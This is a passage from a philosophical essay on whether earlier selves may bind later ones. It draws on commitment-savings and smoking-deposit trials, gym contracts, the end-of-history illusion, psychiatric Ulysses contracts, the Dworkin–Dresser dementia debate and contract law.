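The trial also gave indirect evidence of how later selves judged the commitment. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached the dates their owners had set. In 109 of them, the owners locked the money up again instead of withdrawing it. Some probably did so because 100 pesos was not worth a trip to the bank, but others renewed the lock even though they had saved enough to earn higher interest elsewhere. They seemed content with what their earlier selves had done, like Schelling's drunken guest the next morning.

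The lock may have protected some clients from other people as well as from themselves. Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked everyone to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one a month later, and to make the same choice with both dates pushed back six months. Women who were impatient about the near dates but patient about the distant ones were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their own later choices. For men, the difference was small and could have been chance. But in *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that married women with little say in household decisions spent more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances after the bank offered them the account. A woman in that position may have wanted to keep the money from her husband, in which case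 her decision to open an account is weak evidence of how well she understood her later self.

### Deposits against smoking

Smokers who want to stop are a better test, since the temptation is their own. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract that the same Philippine bank offered to smokers its staff met in the street. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or did not turn up.

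Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. They had been too optimistic. When the staff first spoke to them, 74% had said that they really would quit soon, but two-thirds failed and lost their money.

The offer still seems to have helped. A year after the first meeting, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, an increase of more than a third. The range depends on how one treats the people who weren't tested.

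It is less clear that the contract itself was responsible. The surprise test in the largest wave of the trial produced these results.

| | Passed, of those tested | Passed, counting everyone untested as a smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the contract | 23.7% | 18.4% |
| Received the offer but declined | 18.1% | 10.7% |
| Control group | 13.7% | 8.5% |

The signers did best, but they were keener to quit from the start. Those who declined also did better than the control group, and because they outnumbered the signers by more than nine to one, they account for most of the overall difference. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more achievable. Chance could also explain some of the difference. Either way, the result supports binding oneself less than the headline figure suggests.

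The smokers who lost their deposits did not necessarily make a mistake by signing. Suppose a woman would pay 10,000 pesos to quit and thinks the contract raises her chances by 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 1,000 pesos to her, more than a typical deposit, so the contract is a good gamble even if she will probably lose. Like Mary with her losing lottery ticket, she may later wish she had not paid and still have no complaint against her earlier self. Giné and colleagues add that those who failed had usually deposited less, and that some said they had at least cut down.

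### Savers who lost money on their own contracts

The earlier selves are harder to defend in a third trial from the Philippines, which John (2018) describes in *When Commitment Fails*. She offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments. Her earlier post about the trial, written as Anett Hofmann, gives the details. The sample had 913 people, a random subset of whom received the offer. Those who accepted designed their own contract, choosing a goal, a date, a weekly payment and a penalty for failure. If they fell three payments behind, the bank closed the account and charged them the penalty.

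On average, the offer greatly increased people's savings at the bank, but 55% of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid a fine. Reporting only the average would have made the account look like a success.

John suggests that many had set their penalties too low. This can be worse than having no penalty. With a penalty of 10 or less, Strotz's planner will still take the 60 on day 10 and will incur the penalty as well.

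| Penalty for taking the 60 | What the planner does on day 10 | Value on day 10 | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | Takes the 60 and pays | 52 | 26 |
| 12 | Waits for the 100 | 50 | 50 |

With a penalty of 12, the earlier self gets what it wanted and the later self is worse off. With a penalty of 8, both selves lose, because the planner still gives in and also incurs the penalty. Someone who is unsure of herself and chooses a small penalty to limit her losses may therefore have picked the worst one available.

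Fernando's case makes us choose between his younger and older selves, but this kind of failure does not. A saver who pays a fine and saves nothing extra has made a bad choice by both her earlier and her later standards.

### Who wants to be bound

Strotz's theory predicts that people will pay for a commitment device if they see that they would otherwise give in to temptation. Economists have often made the reverse inference, treating the choice of a device as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this inference in an experiment with 1,248 participants, offering people contracts that would penalise them for going to the gym too little. Many accepted, and they exercised significantly more as a result.

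Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that penalised people for going to the gym too often. About half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. The same person is unlikely to need protection from going both too rarely and too often, so some of them had presumably misunderstood the offer or felt they ought to accept it.

Other results support the same conclusion. People whose behaviour or expectations were more inconsistent were hardly more likely than others to want a contract. When the experimenters told people about their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although under Strotz's theory a planner who discovers the problem should want a device more. Perhaps people who see how often they give in also see that they would probably give in despite the penalty, as John's savers did.

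Using a model fitted to the data, Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering these contracts left people worse off overall. They also estimated that paying people a fixed amount per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently. Both estimates depend on the model, which requires an assumption about which of a person's preferences measure her welfare. The finding about contradictory contracts doesn't require that assumption. If many people will sign either contract, a signature is poor evidence that the earlier self understood the later one.

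The evidence from the trials on Verbeek's doctor is therefore mixed. Earlier selves often know that they will be tempted, and their precautions occasionally work. They are much worse at judging how strong the temptation will be and what would overcome it. Verbeek could reply that he was defending plain resolutions, which cost nothing when they fail, but these have even less to enforce them than commitments backed by a small fine.

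### Forecasting one's own values

In all of these trials, people wanted roughly the same thing throughout. The smokers who failed the test had not decided that smoking was good for them. Fernando, by contrast, expects his values to change and believes he knows how they will change.

People seem to believe that they have changed a great deal but will stay much the same from now on. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. For example, 40-year-olds remembered changing more than 30-year-olds expected to change.

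In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. If tastes change as much in the next decade as in the last, the first group was offering too much.

People may remember more change than really happened, which weakens the comparison. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to check for this using a separate survey that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. Those adults had changed more than the volunteers predicted for themselves. But this check covers only personality, and Blandine's problem concerns values.

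A second difficulty is that a person's best prediction may be her present answer even if she expects to change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of music in her life at 5 out of 10, and thinks it equally likely that in ten years she will rate it at 3 or at 7. Her best single guess is 5, which implies no change, although she is certain that her rating will move by 2 points. A study that compares such guesses with the changes people remember will find an illusion even if nobody has one. To avoid this, researchers need to ask people directly how much they expect to change, regardless of direction.

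If the illusion is real, it weakens the claims of earlier selves. Someone who signs an irrevocable form at 30 because she assumes her feelings won't change hasn't considered whether to overrule a later self who disagrees. Fernando has at least faced that question. But the illusion would affect the present self just as much. Blandine has loved physics for a fortnight and is about to organise her life around it. At 15 she may have been just as sure about music. So she can't use the illusion to dismiss her earlier self's confidence without also doubting her own.

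### Psychiatric Ulysses contracts

Some people have seen their own judgment change and change back several times. During a manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may feel better than ever while she spends her savings, leaves her job and refuses treatment. Afterward she may be horrified. A psychiatric Ulysses contract lets her arrange, while she is well, for doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses.

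In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed the views of people in the United Kingdom with bipolar disorder on self-binding directives. Of the 565 people who explained their views, 82% were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these gave as their main reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% were against. Some of them doubted that the directives would work in practice, while others defended the validity of what they thought when unwell or worried about their human rights.

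These respondents are better placed to judge than Ulysses, who had only Circe's word for what the song would do to him. Many had been through several episodes and knew how they had felt during and afterwards. But they chose to take part, and very unwell people seldom fill in long questionnaires, so their views are probably underrepresented. Schelling noticed the same gap in his own writing about getting out of bed. The survey also measures what people want, not whether those treated under such a directive are later glad of it.

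Suppose a woman signed a directive last year and now tells her doctor, fluently and angrily, that she has changed her mind. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) asks why her present wishes should lack the authority of her earlier ones. He argues that she had the authority to bind herself only if her earlier statement expresses the values she still holds better than her present one does. He rejects the idea that the earlier decision takes priority because it came first or took the form of a contract.

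This test would often uphold the directive. If the woman still values her marriage and her work, and mania is driving her to throw them away, last year's request expresses her present values better than her present protests do. Pettigrew treats the case of Bill, a dying atheist, similarly.

The test gives the opposite result for Fernando. Once he retires, his wish to keep the money will express his values better than the form he signed in his youth, so he has no authority to ask anyone to enforce the form against his later objections. The Russian nobleman's wife would be free to release her husband for the same reason, provided that his ideals are really gone. Franklin-Hall's test gives the earlier self no standing of its own, because its decision counts when it expresses the later self's values better than the later self's own wishes do.

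Deciding which values are still a person's own is difficult. A manic woman may insist that she never really cared about her job, and occasionally someone who says this is right. If she has returned to the same values after every earlier episode, her doctors have some reason to think that she never lost them. Doctors have no such evidence in a first episode or when the change is permanent.

### Dworkin and Dresser

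Dementia is usually a change of that second kind. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her sandwiches and her painting, and read the same mystery novels without remembering their plots. Suppose she had signed a document years earlier, while competent, refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

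Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but her earlier self did. Dworkin called her right to have that view respected "precedent autonomy". As the philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes, Dworkin held that a person's present autonomy overrides her precedent autonomy as long as she is competent. Blandine is competent, so Dworkin would give her younger self no authority over her.

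The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*. She doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed, since many take each day as it comes. She also doubted that people who sign such documents understand what they are deciding. A healthy woman may imagine dementia as constant misery and never picture someone contentedly painting. Above all, Dresser thought the doctors' first concern should be the patient in front of them, who would lose a life she enjoys.

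Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. If healthy people regularly expect dementia to be worse than patients find it, their directives are based on a factual mistake, much like Alex's vow to pay for play pumps. Researchers could also find out how many people care about the shape of their lives. But suppose Margo had nursed her mother through the disease, knew that she might well be happy, and still refused treatment because she did not want her life to end that way. Dresser's point about ignorance would no longer apply. Dworkin would still let Margo die and Dresser would still treat her, because they disagree about whether a person keeps an interest in something she can no longer understand.

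Franklin-Hall's test depends on the same issue. If Margo's old values are still hers, although she has forgotten them, the document reflects them better than her enjoyment of the day does. If they are no longer hers, the document doesn't reflect anyone's values, and she should get her antibiotics.

### Bargains people regret

Contract law holds people to what their earlier selves promised, even if they come to regret it. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, explains that American courts look at what the parties agreed to when they made the contract, not at what they want when it is time to perform it. A court may excuse someone if an unforeseeable event, such as the destruction of the thing he promised to sell, makes performance impracticable. It will almost never excuse him because he himself has changed, even if he feels like a different person.

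So contract law makes exceptions for some new information but hardly any for new values. The woman planning her party had reason to ask her later self to follow much the same rule.

Matsumura describes a group of cases where courts have departed from the rule. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, decided in Massachusetts in 2000, a married couple had frozen several embryos during fertility treatment. On the clinic's form, the wife wrote that if they separated, the embryos should go to her for implantation, and her husband signed. They later had twins and then divorced. She asked for the four remaining embryos, and he objected. The court found that the form was not a binding agreement between them. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement, because it would not force anyone to become a parent against his will.

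The husband couldn't claim that events had taken him by surprise, since the form dealt with exactly what had happened. He had simply changed his mind. Matsumura argues that in cases like this courts treat the person who signed and the person who objects as two selves and protect the later one. He thinks they have no good reason to. Choices about parenthood are certainly central to a person's life, but the husband's first choice was about parenthood too, so this can't show why the second should prevail. He also warns that the argument is hard to contain. If a change of heart can free a man from his promises, it might also free him from punishment for his earlier crimes. (He allows that the courts' real motive may be an older reluctance to enforce agreements within families.)

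Franklin-Hall's test would explain the court's decision well if the husband had bound only himself, since by the time of the divorce his refusal reflected his values better than the form did. But his wife was also a party to the agreement. She may have planned her treatment around it, and a rule that lets him withdraw makes it riskier for other couples to rely on what they sign. Her claim doesn't depend on whether he judged better when he signed than when he refused. Courts hold people to foolish bargains as well as wise ones, because the other party is entitled to rely on them.

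Blandine made no bargain with anyone, and neither would Fernando if he only resolved to give. The law's main reason for ignoring regret does not apply when there is no other party.

### Predicting well and having authority

Different evidence would change some of the disagreements about past selves. If trials showed that people who overrule their resolutions nearly always regret it, Verbeek and Holton could ask for more loyalty to past decisions. Even someone who thinks that only the present self decides would then have reason to trust those decisions more. Evidence that people rarely foresee how they will change would favour leaving later selves free, at least where the decision can't be undone.

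But accurately predicting what a person will want does not give anyone the authority to decide for that person. If Fernando's neighbour could forecast exactly what Fernando will want to do with his pension in thirty years, nobody would let the neighbour decide where the money goes. Fernando already knows that he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he still wants to give it to charity. So no trial could show him that he is mistaken about what his older self will want, or show his older self that his younger self was wrong to care about charity.
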